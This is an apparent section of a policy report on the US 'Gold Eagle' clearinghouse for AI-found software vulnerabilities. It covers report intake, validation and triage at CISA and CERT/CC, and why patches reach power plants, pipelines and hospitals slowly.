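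A month later, CISA described Gold Eagle more narrowly. Its 14 August fact sheet, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, called it "a software capability" for taking in AI-generated reports, validating them and removing duplicates. That definition leaves out the engineers and the plan for dividing up the scanning. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein lists one further function, getting validated information to vendors, operators and federal agencies faster, though this information does not itself fix the flaws.

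CISA may have been describing only its own part of the work, while Treasury and the Pentagon do the rest out of public view. Or officials may have promised more in July than they could build. Public information doesn't show which explanation is right. The Stack was unimpressed from the start, and the headline of its *Gold Eagle* article called the new system "a lot like the old one".

### One report, from finder to operator

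Suppose a security company's model finds the missing length check in the library. The company could report it through VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, a web platform that CERT/CC built in 2020 so that finders, vendors and coordinators could work from one case file. The law firm Steptoe notes that anyone can use it, even anonymously. On CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, the finder is asked for the product and version, a technical description of the flaw, the access an attacker would need, and any special tools used to find it, and can attach one file of up to 10 megabytes.

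That form suits a person reporting one flaw, or a few in the same product. A company with 3,000 findings in hundreds of programs would need a way to submit them in bulk, and Gold Eagle presumably provides one. CISA calls Gold Eagle an additional reporting channel and tells people with "traditional" disclosures to keep using VINCE. The public descriptions don't specify a format for bulk reports or who may submit them. It is also unclear which channel a researcher should use to report a single flaw found with a model.

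Accounts differ on whether reports go first to VINCE or to Gold Eagle. In July, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called the platform from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, CERT/CC's parent, the "intake portion" of the clearinghouse. Steptoe took this to mean that VINCE collects reports and refers them to Gold Eagle. ExecutiveGov's account of CISA's August release reverses the order, with Gold Eagle sorting the reports and VINCE opening cases for those that qualify. The August version is probably right, since it is later and comes from the agency that helps run the tool.

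To validate a report, software might only check that it is complete and that the code it describes exists, or it might try to trigger the flaw on an isolated machine, as the AI developers' own tools do. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that automation and AI would "analyze and prioritize" reports before CERT/CC's staff saw them, which could describe either method. Officials have not disclosed which models do the analysis, how often they are wrong, or whether a person confirms each result before it reaches a maintainer. Hardware probably also limits the choice of method, because a model can run an open-source library on any computer, but testing the same flaw in a pump controller may require the controller.

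*Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) describes how analysts who support CISA at Idaho National Laboratory catch duplicates by comparing each new report with existing CVE records, old cases and earlier publications. Gold Eagle is meant to do this with software, though nobody has explained how. The task is hard because reports of the same flaw can look different. One model may report a crash in the billing program and another a crash in the pump controller, when both come from the same missing check. Two different mistakes a few lines apart may also look like one, and software that merged them would miss a real flaw.

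Repeat reports of unpublished flaws are even harder to catch, because Gold Eagle can recognize a repeat only if it has already received the first report. If the other finder went straight to the volunteer, or to a private scheme such as Akrites, the volunteer still hears about the flaw twice.

Officials have not published the criteria for ranking either. A reasonable guess is that they resemble those in the risk-based patching directive that CISA issued to federal agencies in June, perhaps with added intelligence about what foreign hackers are after. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling flaws, argues in the firm's *Gold Eagle* that no central ranking can suit everybody. She says at least two of the directive's four criteria depend on the organization applying them, so a hospital, a bank and a federal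 agency should patch in different orders.

She is right about operators. But a maintainer with thirty reports and time for three has a simpler choice, and a national list could help if the people who draw it up know where the code runs, which often nobody does. Few companies document the open-source code in their commercial products, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, and in 2021 CISA and industry needed months to find and fix the software that contained Log4j, a flawed logging tool.

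A report that gets this far may still not be assigned a coordinator. CISA says it opens a case for reports that meet its disclosure requirements, and CERT/CC's published criteria for taking a case give an idea of what that involves. CERT/CC staff consider, among other things, whether the vendor has gone about two weeks without replying, whether the flaw affects several vendors, and whether it could do damage nationwide. The library's flaw would qualify because it affects two vendors' products. A flaw in one obscure program whose vendor responds to reports probably would not, and the finder and the vendor would handle it themselves. Nobody has explained what Gold Eagle does with a valid report that does not become a case.

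On 17 September CISA opened VINCE-NT, a replacement case system that it hosts and manages itself, according to SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026) reports that CISA planned to move active cases over within weeks and leave inactive ones in the old system. CERT/CC still takes reports, but since 17 November anyone who wants CISA to act has had to use the new platform. Gold Eagle's cases presumably now open there too, although neither article mentions Gold Eagle. The move also means that CISA itself holds a collection of unfixed flaws that would be valuable to hackers.

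Once a case is open, it follows the old disclosure procedure, so this step is the best documented. An analyst puts the finder and the vendor in touch, and CISA works with the vendor on a patch or another mitigation, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. The engineers from the July briefing would be new. If they write patches for overworked volunteers, Gold Eagle could do for the library roughly what OpenAI's Patch the Planet does for projects that sign up. Officials have not said how many engineers there are, who employs them or what they have fixed. The team also can't force a vendor to act, since Gold Eagle coordinates fixes but doesn't order them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

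The water plant depends most on the final step, the notice to operators. Under CISA's standard process, the agency may arrange for operators to obtain, test and apply a mitigation before the public hears of the flaw, "when possible and where necessary". Otherwise they learn of it when the public does. Gold Eagle could improve on this, since the senior official at the July briefing said its administrators were creating a system to tell the people who need to know about flaws without leaks. There is no public sign that they have finished it, and no description of who would receive the notices. A large power company with a security team is a more obvious candidate than the one person who looks after the computers at a town waterworks. The government has never had a good list of such waterworks.

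### A month of reports, with invented numbers

The government hasn't said how many reports arrive or how many people read them, so the figures in this example are invented. They show how each step limits the next.

Suppose Gold Eagle receives 10,000 reports a month and software discards the 40% that are duplicates, leaving 6,000. Twenty analysts with 120 hours each have 2,400 hours to check them. If each report takes four hours, they check 600, and the backlog grows by 5,400 a month. If automation cuts the time to 20 minutes, they can check all 6,000 in 2,000 hours, with 400 hours left over. Suppose also that 80% of the reports are valid and that maintainers can fix at most 1,000 flaws a month.

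| Invented monthly figures | Four hours a report | Twenty minutes a report |
|---|---|---|
| Reports left after removing duplicates | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Reports checked | 600 | 6,000 |
| Growth in unchecked reports | 5,400 | 0 |
| Flaws confirmed and passed to maintainers | 480 | 4,800 |
| Flaws fixed | 480 | 1,000 |
| Growth in real flaws that nobody has fixed | 4,320 | 3,800 |

Checking reports twelve times as fast only roughly doubles the number of fixes, because maintainers can handle just 1,000 flaws a month. Real, unfixed flaws still accumulate by 3,800 a month, only 12% more slowly than before. Analysts find enough real flaws to reach the maintainers' limit when they check 1,250 reports a month, which requires each check to take a little under two hours. Checking faster than that moves the queue from the clearinghouse to the maintainers.

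The hypothetical figure of 1,000 may be too high. Between late May and early November, Anthropic sent open-source maintainers roughly 650 new reports a month, while the number of patches it knew of rose by about 100 a month.

After that point, the choice of which flaws to fix matters most. A flaw picked at random from the 4,800 has about a one-in-five chance of being fixed that month. If a few hundred are dangerous and the ranking puts those first, maintainers can fix all of them, and the growing remainder matters much less. Attaching a tested patch to each report would also let maintainers fix more flaws.

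### Scanning outside the scheme

Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that "deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent." Independent researchers will keep scanning whatever they like and writing directly to maintainers, and a voluntary scheme can't stop them. She thinks the government has a better chance of keeping its own agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

But the scheme can help even if not everyone joins. According to Cybersecurity Dive's launch report, it aims to spread the country's vulnerability hunters and their AI tools over as much software as possible. A few companies with large models and budgets probably produce a large share of the machine-made reports, so if Anthropic, OpenAI and a handful of others coordinated, popular projects would receive fewer duplicates. Coordination would also save the finders work. Gunter Ollmann, chief technology officer of the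 security company Cobalt, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that duplicate scanning wastes time analysts could spend on fixes.

Some overlap is still worth keeping, because a second scan may catch flaws the first one missed. If two finders report the same flaw independently, an attacker's model is also more likely to find it. Assigning each program to a single scanner would save money, but it would remove this evidence of which flaws attackers are more likely to find.

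### Who would check the reports

Dan Lorenc of Chainguard considers validation an outdated worry, but Moussouris writes that people still do most of the validation and fixing. How much work validation takes depends a good deal on who receives the report. A company with a security team and a good model can probably check findings in its own code quickly. Curl's maintainers had to examine even the reports from Anthropic's scanner that they rejected. A clearinghouse that took over validation would save projects like curl significant time.

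The clearinghouse wouldn't install fixes, however. Krell, a security practitioner quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, says that "coordination does not create the engineers, maintenance windows or vendor resources" that fixes require. He points out that federal agencies are already missing deadlines for fixing the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which has more than 1,600 entries. Those agencies are under a binding directive. A utility that isn't is unlikely to keep up with a longer list of flaws that attackers might use.

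In August, CERT/CC's analysts were due to read the reports that the software passed on. Moussouris said the center lacked the funding for enough analysts, and that reports could wait weeks or even months. Ruggiero's account implies that automation would first reduce the number of reports. Lorenc expects few reports anyway, because most people who find flaws will go to the vendor or maintainer and turn to the clearinghouse only "when you know something needs national coordination". That would reduce the analysts' workload, but it would also make Gold Eagle a much more modest project than the one in the order.

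Since the switch to VINCE-NT, much of this burden has fallen on CISA. Idaho National Laboratory helps with its cases, but the agency has lost about a third of its staff under Trump and may lose more. In November, senators questioned Michael LoSapio, the President's nominee to lead CISA, about proposed cuts to its budget and workforce, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a reprinted *Wall Street Journal* report. LoSapio is one of several nominees facing obstacles to confirmation. At a security conference in August, the acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" of flaws. That is sensible advice for operators, and his own analysts will probably have to follow it too.

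Moussouris's warning is plausible, but it is hard to test because the number of analysts working on Gold Eagle at each organization isn't public. A few months of data on waiting times would settle it.

### Treasury or CISA

The order put Treasury in charge. The department has some claim to the job because it knows the large banks well, and they were among the first companies to use Mythos. But in National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, the law firm K&L Gates reads Treasury's public statements as a sign that Gold Eagle will emphasize financial institutions early on. Flaws in other infrastructure, such as pump controllers, would then be handled later.

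Moussouris objects that finders and vendors hand over dangerous information only to people they trust, and that over decades they have built that trust with CERT/CC and working relationships with CISA. Treasury, she says, "has neither the coordination mission nor those relationships". Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, adds that Congress gave the job to CISA before Trump hollowed out the agency. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites statutes that at least partly support his point. They let the agency receive information about flaws in critical infrastructure and let its parent department set procedures for disclosing them.

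CISA recently had trouble receiving a report about its own security. In May 2026 it learned from a journalist that keys to its cloud systems were in a public code repository. A researcher at the security company GitGuardian had found them, and nine notification emails had gone unanswered, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). The researcher also tried the agency's disclosure platform, which handles flaws in other people's products. CISA admitted that its channels "were not well defined" and published a frank account in July. Six days later, it joined four allied agencies in advising vendors to acknowledge reports within two or three business days.

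The episode concerned CISA's own systems, so it is weak evidence about how the agency handles a flaw in a vendor's controller, but it shows that a report can get lost before anyone has validated or ranked it. Treasury is not clearly the safer choice either. Cybernews reports that the November breach there reached the department's financial crimes bureau, though nobody has linked that breach to Gold Eagle.

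CISA has the stronger case on competence to lead the clearinghouse. It already manages the disclosure cases and helps to run the new tool, so Treasury's lead may not matter much to a single report. It could matter when the same engineers are needed for two flaws, such as one in payment software and one in a pump controller, because the order makes Treasury responsible for the clearinghouse that ranks them. In July, SC Media noted that the administration had not specified which agency would run daily operations. CISA later said that it was helping to run the clearinghouse, which only partly answers the question.

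The National Cyber Director might have settled such conflicts, but Cairncross, who had presented Gold Eagle to the press, left that office abruptly in November. Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer and a former security executive at Unilever, became acting director, according to Gulf News' *Major outages prompt firing of US cybersecurity director Sean Cairncross*. Trump told reporters that he "didn't think that person was good enough", while someone close to Cairncross said he had resigned, according to Outlook India's *How Sean Cairncross Fell Out Of Favour With The Trump*. Senators had questioned his lack of cybersecurity experience when they confirmed him. Davies has much more, but she has not publicly set out plans for Gold Eagle.

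The departure followed outages at banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies, which the *Wall Street Journal* report attributes to patches for flaws that AI had found. No report shows that those patches went through Gold Eagle, but preventing such disruption is part of its purpose. In July the senior official had promised fixes delivered "in a way that mitigates risk for industry absorbing them", and a clearinghouse that rushed out patches without that care could cause similar outages.

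### Whether the government should run one at all

Stamos would rather the government had stayed out. "The private sector is doing a great job here," he told Cybersecurity Dive, and he wants the government to restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships with operators. Noah Ringler, who used to lead AI policy work at the Department of Homeland Security, says it is unclear why a separate clearinghouse was needed when the money could have gone to the existing ones. Moussouris says Gold Eagle partly overlaps with each of the three private schemes, Akrites, Athena and Lightwell.

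Support for a public clearinghouse comes largely from people concerned about the organizations that would receive its information. Bob Costello, formerly CISA's chief information officer, told GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that shared information could "level the playing field" for local governments and other small operators that can't find flaws themselves. Lorenc, who runs a private scheme, calls telling people about a flaw and what to do about it "a really important role for the government". The government also has information that Chainguard and IBM don't, such as which industries a foreign intelligence service is trying to get into.

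Gold Eagle could also help with old equipment by publicizing the patches that users sometimes write for versions of a program that the maintainer no longer supports. A controller vendor that built its product around a ten-year-old copy of the library, for example, would benefit from such a patch.

Stamos's argument is fairly convincing for finding flaws and writing patches, where companies have the models and most of the engineers. It is weak for warning operators, because Athena and Lightwell serve their own members and customers first. Neither has any obligation to a town waterworks, so somebody with a public duty has to warn it.

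Ringler's objection is harder to answer, because the job didn't have to go to a new body. The White House says that Gold Eagle uses "existing authorities and resources", and the order provided no money. Any staff it has must therefore come from other work, quite possibly from CISA's existing programs for warning and advising operators. Moussouris sees real value in a clearinghouse that validates reports, removes duplicates and routes fixes to everyone affected, but says that value depends on good execution and funding.

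### Results so far

As of 4 December 2026, nearly five months after the launch, there appears to be no public count of the reports Gold Eagle has handled, no public list of participants, and no patch that a vendor or maintainer has publicly credited to it.

The White House declined to name the companies involved at the launch, according to Gold's CNN report, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. SC Media expected Anthropic to take part, and officials mentioned its Mythos model, but this doesn't establish which companies joined. Companies unsure of their legal protection may have asked not to be named.

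Gold Eagle may have made progress despite the lack of figures. Flaws have to stay secret for a while before disclosure, and a maintainer who fixes one may not know or care which government tool sorted the report. But officials could publish totals without revealing individual flaws, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, even if those totals are imperfect. If CERT/CC's 45-day limit applied, most flaws that Gold Eagle received before mid-October should be public by now, so officials could cite some finished cases if there are any.

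In July, Moussouris asked the government to record how long patches took, how many flaws got fixed and how often the flaws came back, before and after the launch. Without a baseline, she told Cybersecurity Dive, "nobody will ever know if this helped". VINCE-NT gives CISA's staff better figures on their own cases, so the agency could probably publish some of this data fairly easily. Those figures would cover the work up to the notice, but not whether a water plant installed the patch.

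## Getting fixes into power plants, pipelines and hospitals

A patch protects a system only after the operator installs it. At a water plant, someone has to hear about the flaw, find out whether the plant's equipment contains it, test the patch, wait for a day when the pumps can stop, install the patch, and check that it worked. This can take an afternoon on an office computer but months in a power plant, pipeline or hospital, where some machines never get a patch.

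### Six steps after the notice

A big power company can learn about a flaw fairly easily because its security staff read CISA's notices, manufacturers' bulletins and warnings from their industry's ISAC. A small hospital may have nobody with that job, and a manufacturer may still be sending its bulletins to a hospital employee who left years ago. Operators also struggle to interpret the warnings they do get, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that infrastructure operators in particular lack information about how flaws could affect them.

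Next, the operator has to find out whether any of its equipment contains the flawed component. The notice names the message-unpacking library, but the label on a pump controller gives only the manufacturer and model. A software bill of materials lists the components inside a product, so the operator can check it for the library. Since 2023, US law has required manufacturers of new connected medical devices to give such a list to their regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Hospitals don't automatically receive the list, and the law doesn't cover the older scanners and infusion pumps they already own.

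Pipeline companies can't rely on any comparable American law. Their controllers are spread across pumping stations over hundreds of miles and often come from several manufacturers. A company without component lists has to ask each manufacturer whether its controllers contain the flawed component. If a manufacturer has gone out of business, nobody can answer that question or write the patch, so the company has to isolate or replace the controller.

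Testing comes next. A power plant's engineers usually wait for the control system's manufacturer to approve a patch, because the manufacturer may refuse to support a system with an unapproved change. Ideally, they then try the patch on a spare controller, if the plant has one. The FDA generally doesn't need to review a change to a certified medical device that only fixes a security flaw, although people in hospitals often believe that every patch needs new approval. The manufacturer still has to make sure the patched device measures and doses correctly. A hospital can't easily do that itself, so it waits for the manufacturer.

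There are good reasons for this caution. Claroty warns in *Value of Gold Eagle Vulnerability Clearinghouse is Coordination* that patches in industrial and medical settings can cause cascading failures and unsafe downtime. Claroty has an interest in making this argument because it sells products that protect such equipment without patching, but few plant engineers would disagree.

Then the operator waits until it can stop the equipment to install the patch. Many power plants schedule their long maintenance outages for spring or autumn, when demand is low, and a nuclear plant typically stops to refuel every 18 to 24 months. A patch that arrives just after an outage may have to wait for the next one. A pipeline company with a backup controller can patch one controller while the other runs, but without a backup it may have to reduce or stop the flow. A hospital can take one infusion pump out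 of service without much trouble, but if it has only one MRI scanner, it has to cancel appointments while the scanner is patched.

Installing a patch often means sending someone to the machine. An operator that has sensibly removed remote connections from its controllers can't update them remotely. Infusion pumps move between hospital wards, so a technician has to find them before updating them.

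Finally, the operator has to check that the new version is running and that the equipment still works properly. It also has to look for intruders, because a patch doesn't remove an attacker who got in before it. The flaw can also come back if a controller breaks a year later and an engineer restores its software from an old backup.

Regulators allow for much of this delay, so an operator can follow the rules and still run flawed software for a long time. For the equipment that matters most to the wider electricity grid, mandatory standards have long given power companies 35 days to assess a new patch and another 35 to install it or write a plan for reducing the risk without it. Federal pipeline rules allow operators to use other protections where a patch would seriously disrupt operations.

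Good figures on how long plants and hospitals take to install patches are scarce. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Mean Time to Breach* cites a 2026 survey by Automox, a company that sells patching software, in which half of organizations took five or more days to patch their systems or couldn't say how long they took. That survey covers general business computing, where patching is easiest. For a rough comparison, many hospital computers still lacked a two-month-old patch when the WannaCry attack hit in 2017.

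### Exploited before the patch exists

A hospital that installed every patch on the day it came out would still be too late to stop some attacks. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimated in March 2026 that attackers in 2025 began exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before its patch was released. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes this to mean that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". The average was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

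The estimate covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Most flaws are not in that group, so the figure doesn't mean that a typical flaw is exploited a week before its patch.

The average time to exploit is also a poor guide to the share of flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it. The average is minus seven days, although nine of the ten patches came out in time. In Mandiant's 2023 data, attackers exploited 70% of the flaws before a patch existed (Breaker Rolfe, 2024), yet the average was plus five days.

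According to Help Net Security, the three flaws that Mandiant's investigators encountered most often in 2025 were all in internet-facing business servers made by SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. A hospital or pipeline company may well run one of these in its offices, but they don't control equipment such as turbines. Much of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) also draws on the company's own investigations, and a town water utility is probably not a typical client.

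Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* gives a much less alarming average time to exploitation of 44 days in 2025, down from 745 in 2020. Flashpoint counts from the day a flaw becomes public, while Mandiant counts from the patch, and they track different sets of flaws. Neither figure measures how much time a particular operator has. But both fell steeply, and both describe the year before Mythos Preview came out.

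AI probably doesn't explain most of that fall. Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures. Any effect of frontier models on the average should show up in the figures for 2026. The models are likely to affect the period just after a patch, since hackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into an exploit within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

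### A timeline for one flaw

We can still use the average to estimate how much an early warning would help. Suppose attackers start exploiting a flaw on day −7 and a patch comes out on day 0. A hospital installs the patch on day 30, and a power plant waits for a maintenance outage on day 180. These delays are invented, but neither is extreme. An operator counts as exposed on each day that attackers are using the flaw somewhere and its own machines are still unprotected.

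| What the operator does | Protected from | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Plant installs the patch during its outage | Day 180 | 187 |
| Plant manages to halve that delay | Day 90 | 97 |
| Hospital installs the patch after a month | Day 30 | 37 |
| Either one installs the patch, or applies a mitigation, on the day of the public notice | Day 0 | 7 |
| Either one applies a mitigation on the day of a private warning | Day −14 | 0 |

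The private warning on day −14 comes a week before the first attack, so even an operator that needs a few days to act can use it. For the message-unpacking library, the mitigation would be the firewall rule that blocks overlong messages. An engineer could add it in an afternoon without stopping a pump, and the plant could then wait reasonably safely for its planned outage.

A clearinghouse could help operators most by getting them a usable mitigation before the attacks begin, though it wouldn't shorten the wait for the outage. Claroty expects such mitigations, which engineers call compensating controls, to remain the usual remedy in plants for the foreseeable future.

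Most of the benefit in the table, though, comes from having a mitigation, even if it is released publicly. If the plant gets the firewall rule with the public notice on day 0, its exposure falls from 187 days to 7. The private warning removes only the remaining seven days. Those days are dangerous because attackers know about the flaw and the plant doesn't, but a clearinghouse that only attached a tested mitigation to every public notice would still help slow operators a great deal.

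Unlike public warnings, private ones can also leak. If one leaked and attackers started on day −14, the operators who hadn't received it would be worse off than with no warning. The hospital would be exposed for 44 days instead of 37, and the plant for 194 instead of 187. The extra week is a small loss for each operator, but a leak could affect every operator in the country, while the warning might reach only a few hundred.

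The example also assumes that a defender found the flaw at least two weeks before the patch. When attackers find it first, the vendor often learns of it from the attack, and no clearinghouse can warn anyone on day −14. There may also be no mitigation. A firewall can block an overlong message, but not an attack that looks exactly like a normal command to open a valve.

### Directive 26-04

CISA has tried to speed up patching at federal agencies, which it has the power to give orders to. On 10 June 2026 it issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells agencies to fix dangerous flaws quickly and lets them put off the rest. According to the security company Tenable, CISA's 2021 directive had set flat deadlines for everything in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. CISA (2026) said one reason for the change was that attackers might use AI.

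An agency now ranks each flaw by whether people can reach the affected machine from the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue of exploited flaws, whether an attacker could automate every step of exploiting it, and whether the attacker would gain total or only partial control of the machine.

The deadlines run from 3 to 60 days, and the least urgent flaws can wait until the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. A flaw that gets the worst answer to all four questions has a three-day deadline. The agency must also check whether anyone broke into the machine before it installed the patch.

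The Mandiant estimate supports that last requirement. In the timeline above, an agency that met a deadline of three days after the patch's release would still have been exposed for ten days, seven of them before the patch existed. A hospital that installs the patch on day 30 has even more reason to look for intruders, but the directive doesn't require it to.

The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and also notes that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch or flaws that attackers are already using but CISA hasn't yet listed. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new deadlines, so it is too early to say how many will meet them. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its corresponding rules.

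Like CISA's earlier directives, this one binds federal civilian agencies but not private operators, and it excludes military and intelligence systems. It does cover the hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs and the hydroelectric dams run by the Interior Department. Contractors' next federal contracts may also include its deadlines. AFCEA reports that CISA "strongly encouraged" other operators of critical infrastructure to adopt the same practices, but they are not required to.

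The four questions would at least take these operators little effort to answer. Under *BOD 26-04* (2026), CISA publishes its own answers to three of them for every flaw with a CVE number, so an operator only has to work out whether its machine is exposed. Taking the machine off the internet can also move a flaw to a later deadline, and for a small utility that is often easier than patching.

But none of the questions covers what the machine does. A print server and the controller that sets the chlorine dose could get the same deadline if attackers could take total control of both and neither faces the internet. An operator would have to add a fifth question about the physical consequences, and perhaps a sixth about whether the equipment can stop safely.

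Meeting the schedule also requires a security team. CISA's implementation guidance advises agencies to decide within two hours of a flaw's listing whether it needs the fastest treatment, to collect evidence and install critical patches within a day, and to finish a report on possible intrusions within three days. One person who looks after a waterworks' computers along with everything else can't meet those deadlines. Wiley Rein worries that people will mistake the directive for a schedule that every organization should follow. A plant that patched its controllers on that schedule might cause the kind of failure it was trying to prevent.

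### When the fix breaks the service

In November 2026, a run of outages drew national attention to that danger. Six of the best known happened within six days. The table lists the causes that the companies and officials gave, as reported mainly in International Business Times UK's *From FAA Flight Halts to NSA Net* (2026), The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, ‘code orange’ issued* and *Tech outage wave reaches US government, Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026).

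| Outage | Cause given | Link to a security patch |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, from 12 November | Software defect tied to an earlier increase in network capacity | None reported |
| Nationwide halt to flights, 13 November | New network equipment in Arkansas; the parties dispute the details | None reported |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Software bug affecting the bank's own hardware systems | None reported |
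| United Airlines, 16 November | None given in the reports | None reported |
| NSA internal network, 17 November | Routine maintenance, according to the NSA | Yes, according to the Director of National Intelligence |
| Apple services, 17 November | An internal update | None reported |

Only the NSA outage has been publicly linked to a flaw that AI helped find. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the agency had been installing patches for a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the world's websites, and that some systems didn't restart properly. Researchers had found the flaw with AI the month before. The NSA hasn't confirmed his account. It has said only that its network suffered a "temporary degradation" during scheduled maintenance, which is consistent with what Clayton said.

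Clayton also offered a broader explanation, telling Fox Business that everybody was upgrading and that the upgraded systems were "not coming back as expected in all cases". Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, blamed a rush to patch AI-found flaws in older systems. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the incidents were completely unrelated, and the causes made public so far support that view better than they support a single explanation. At least three of the other five outages involved changes to a system, but nobody has shown that those changes fixed security flaws, let alone flaws found by AI.

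The halt to flights is the best documented of the six. It lasted about four and a half hours, and airlines cancelled nearly 10,000 flights afterward. According to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that a technician had tried and failed to install a new device in Arkansas in October, then tried again on 13 November. The technician didn't know that the fiber-optic line he was connecting was faulty. He forced the installation through, and a flood of signals spread over an old backup line and across the network.

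Bedford's account is preliminary, and the companies don't fully agree with it or with each other. The contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Burke (2026) reports in *L3Harris Technologies* that Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new device, says the device did not fail and performed exactly as the installer had configured it.

None of these accounts describes a security patch, but the case is still relevant to power plants. Technicians had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times before without trouble, according to WSOC-TV's *FAA leader to face Congress*. The change had worked at dozens of sites but failed at one with a damaged cable and old equipment around it. An engineer who insists on testing a patch at her own plant, after the manufacturer has already tested it, is guarding against this kind of failure.

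Officials say they have found no sign of a cyberattack behind these six outages. According to Cybernews, unnamed sources told NBC News that a cyberattack may have caused a separate outage at the Department of Agriculture. There is no evidence that job cuts caused any of the failures, although several of the organizations had cut staff beforehand.

November may not have been as unusual as it felt, either. Rob Karas, a CISA official whose team compared the outages with those of the previous 52 weeks, said they were "up a little bit", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). His comparison counts outages across the internet, so it gives no extra weight to one that grounds the country's airlines. Still, it suggests that botched patches weren't yet causing widespread outages across the economy.

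The worry behind Clayton's remark is still sound. Suppose each patch has a 1% chance of interrupting a service. An operator that installs ten patches a year has about a 10% chance of at least one interruption, while one that installs a hundred has about a 63% chance. If AI multiplies the number of flaws that operators feel they must fix, it will also multiply these interruptions, unless operators test more carefully or install fewer patches.

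They can do some of both. Installing several patches in one maintenance outage requires only one restart and one round of tests, though it makes a failure harder to trace. A hospital group can patch one site first and wait a few days before patching the others. Patching the exposed machines first and leaving the isolated ones until the next upgrade, as Directive 26-04 allows, considerably reduces the number of urgent changes. All of these methods leave some machines unpatched for longer, so they work best with a mitigation already in place.

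### Small operators

A large utility can do these things with its existing staff, but a small one is often short of the people who know the equipment best. CyberScoop reports that many power plants and water utilities are losing skilled workers to retirement. Government guidance also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when systems fail. Discussing the November outages, Liz Fong-Jones, who has worked on software reliability for 20 years, argued that a system's resilience comes partly from the experienced people who run it, so staff cuts reduce the margin of safety.

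Most of the help available is advice and tools. CISA will scan a utility's internet-facing machines for free, and the June order directed the agency to help rural hospitals and local utilities get better tools but provided no new money. A scan is useful because it answers the one question in the directive that CISA can't answer in advance for everyone. But this help doesn't include funding for a spare controller to test patches on or for a technician to drive to a pumping station.

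AI developers have acknowledged the problem. In late August more than 100 technology, security and financial companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter about the coming wave of AI-driven attacks. They called on frontier AI companies to provide "significant funding, training, and hands-on support", especially for infrastructure operators, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They also urged governments to fund cyber defense. The letter described fairly accurately what small operators need but left open who would pay for it. It contained no financial commitments, according to IANS Research's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026).

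Public money tends to follow failures that everyone notices. Congress gave the FAA $12.5 billion last year to modernize air traffic control, and after the halt to flights the Transportation Secretary nearly doubled his latest request, to $50 billion. Lawmakers may well refuse part of it, but a water utility that goes another year without a new industrial controller has no such visible failure to cite when it asks for money.

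The most recent advice comes from the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, an industry group that already had nearly 50 leading companies in energy, water, finance, transport, communications and information technology. On 25 November it announced that chief executives from six more sectors, including healthcare, had joined, and it published guidance called *The Warning Before the Wave*. In it, the group asks business leaders which services they must protect first, how quickly they can act on a serious weakness, whether real tests have proved they can recover, and who is responsible for the remaining risks.

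The alliance recommends replacing or securing outdated technology behind essential services, testing changes before rolling them out widely, using temporary protections while permanent fixes are being prepared, and rehearsing recovery with suppliers. It admits that "every change carries some risk. So does inaction." This advice is more balanced than that of the Five Eyes agencies, which in June came close to simply telling operators to patch faster.

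The guidance draws on the experience of the alliance's members, most of whom have security departments and spare equipment. A small waterworks may answer the question about responsibility by naming the same person for every risk, and that person may have a few hours a week for security. The question about recovery suits such a plant better. Its staff can shut off the controller on a quiet day and run the pumps by hand. This costs little and shows whether the town would still have water if an attacker or a bad patch stopped the controller.

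## Why companies join or stay out

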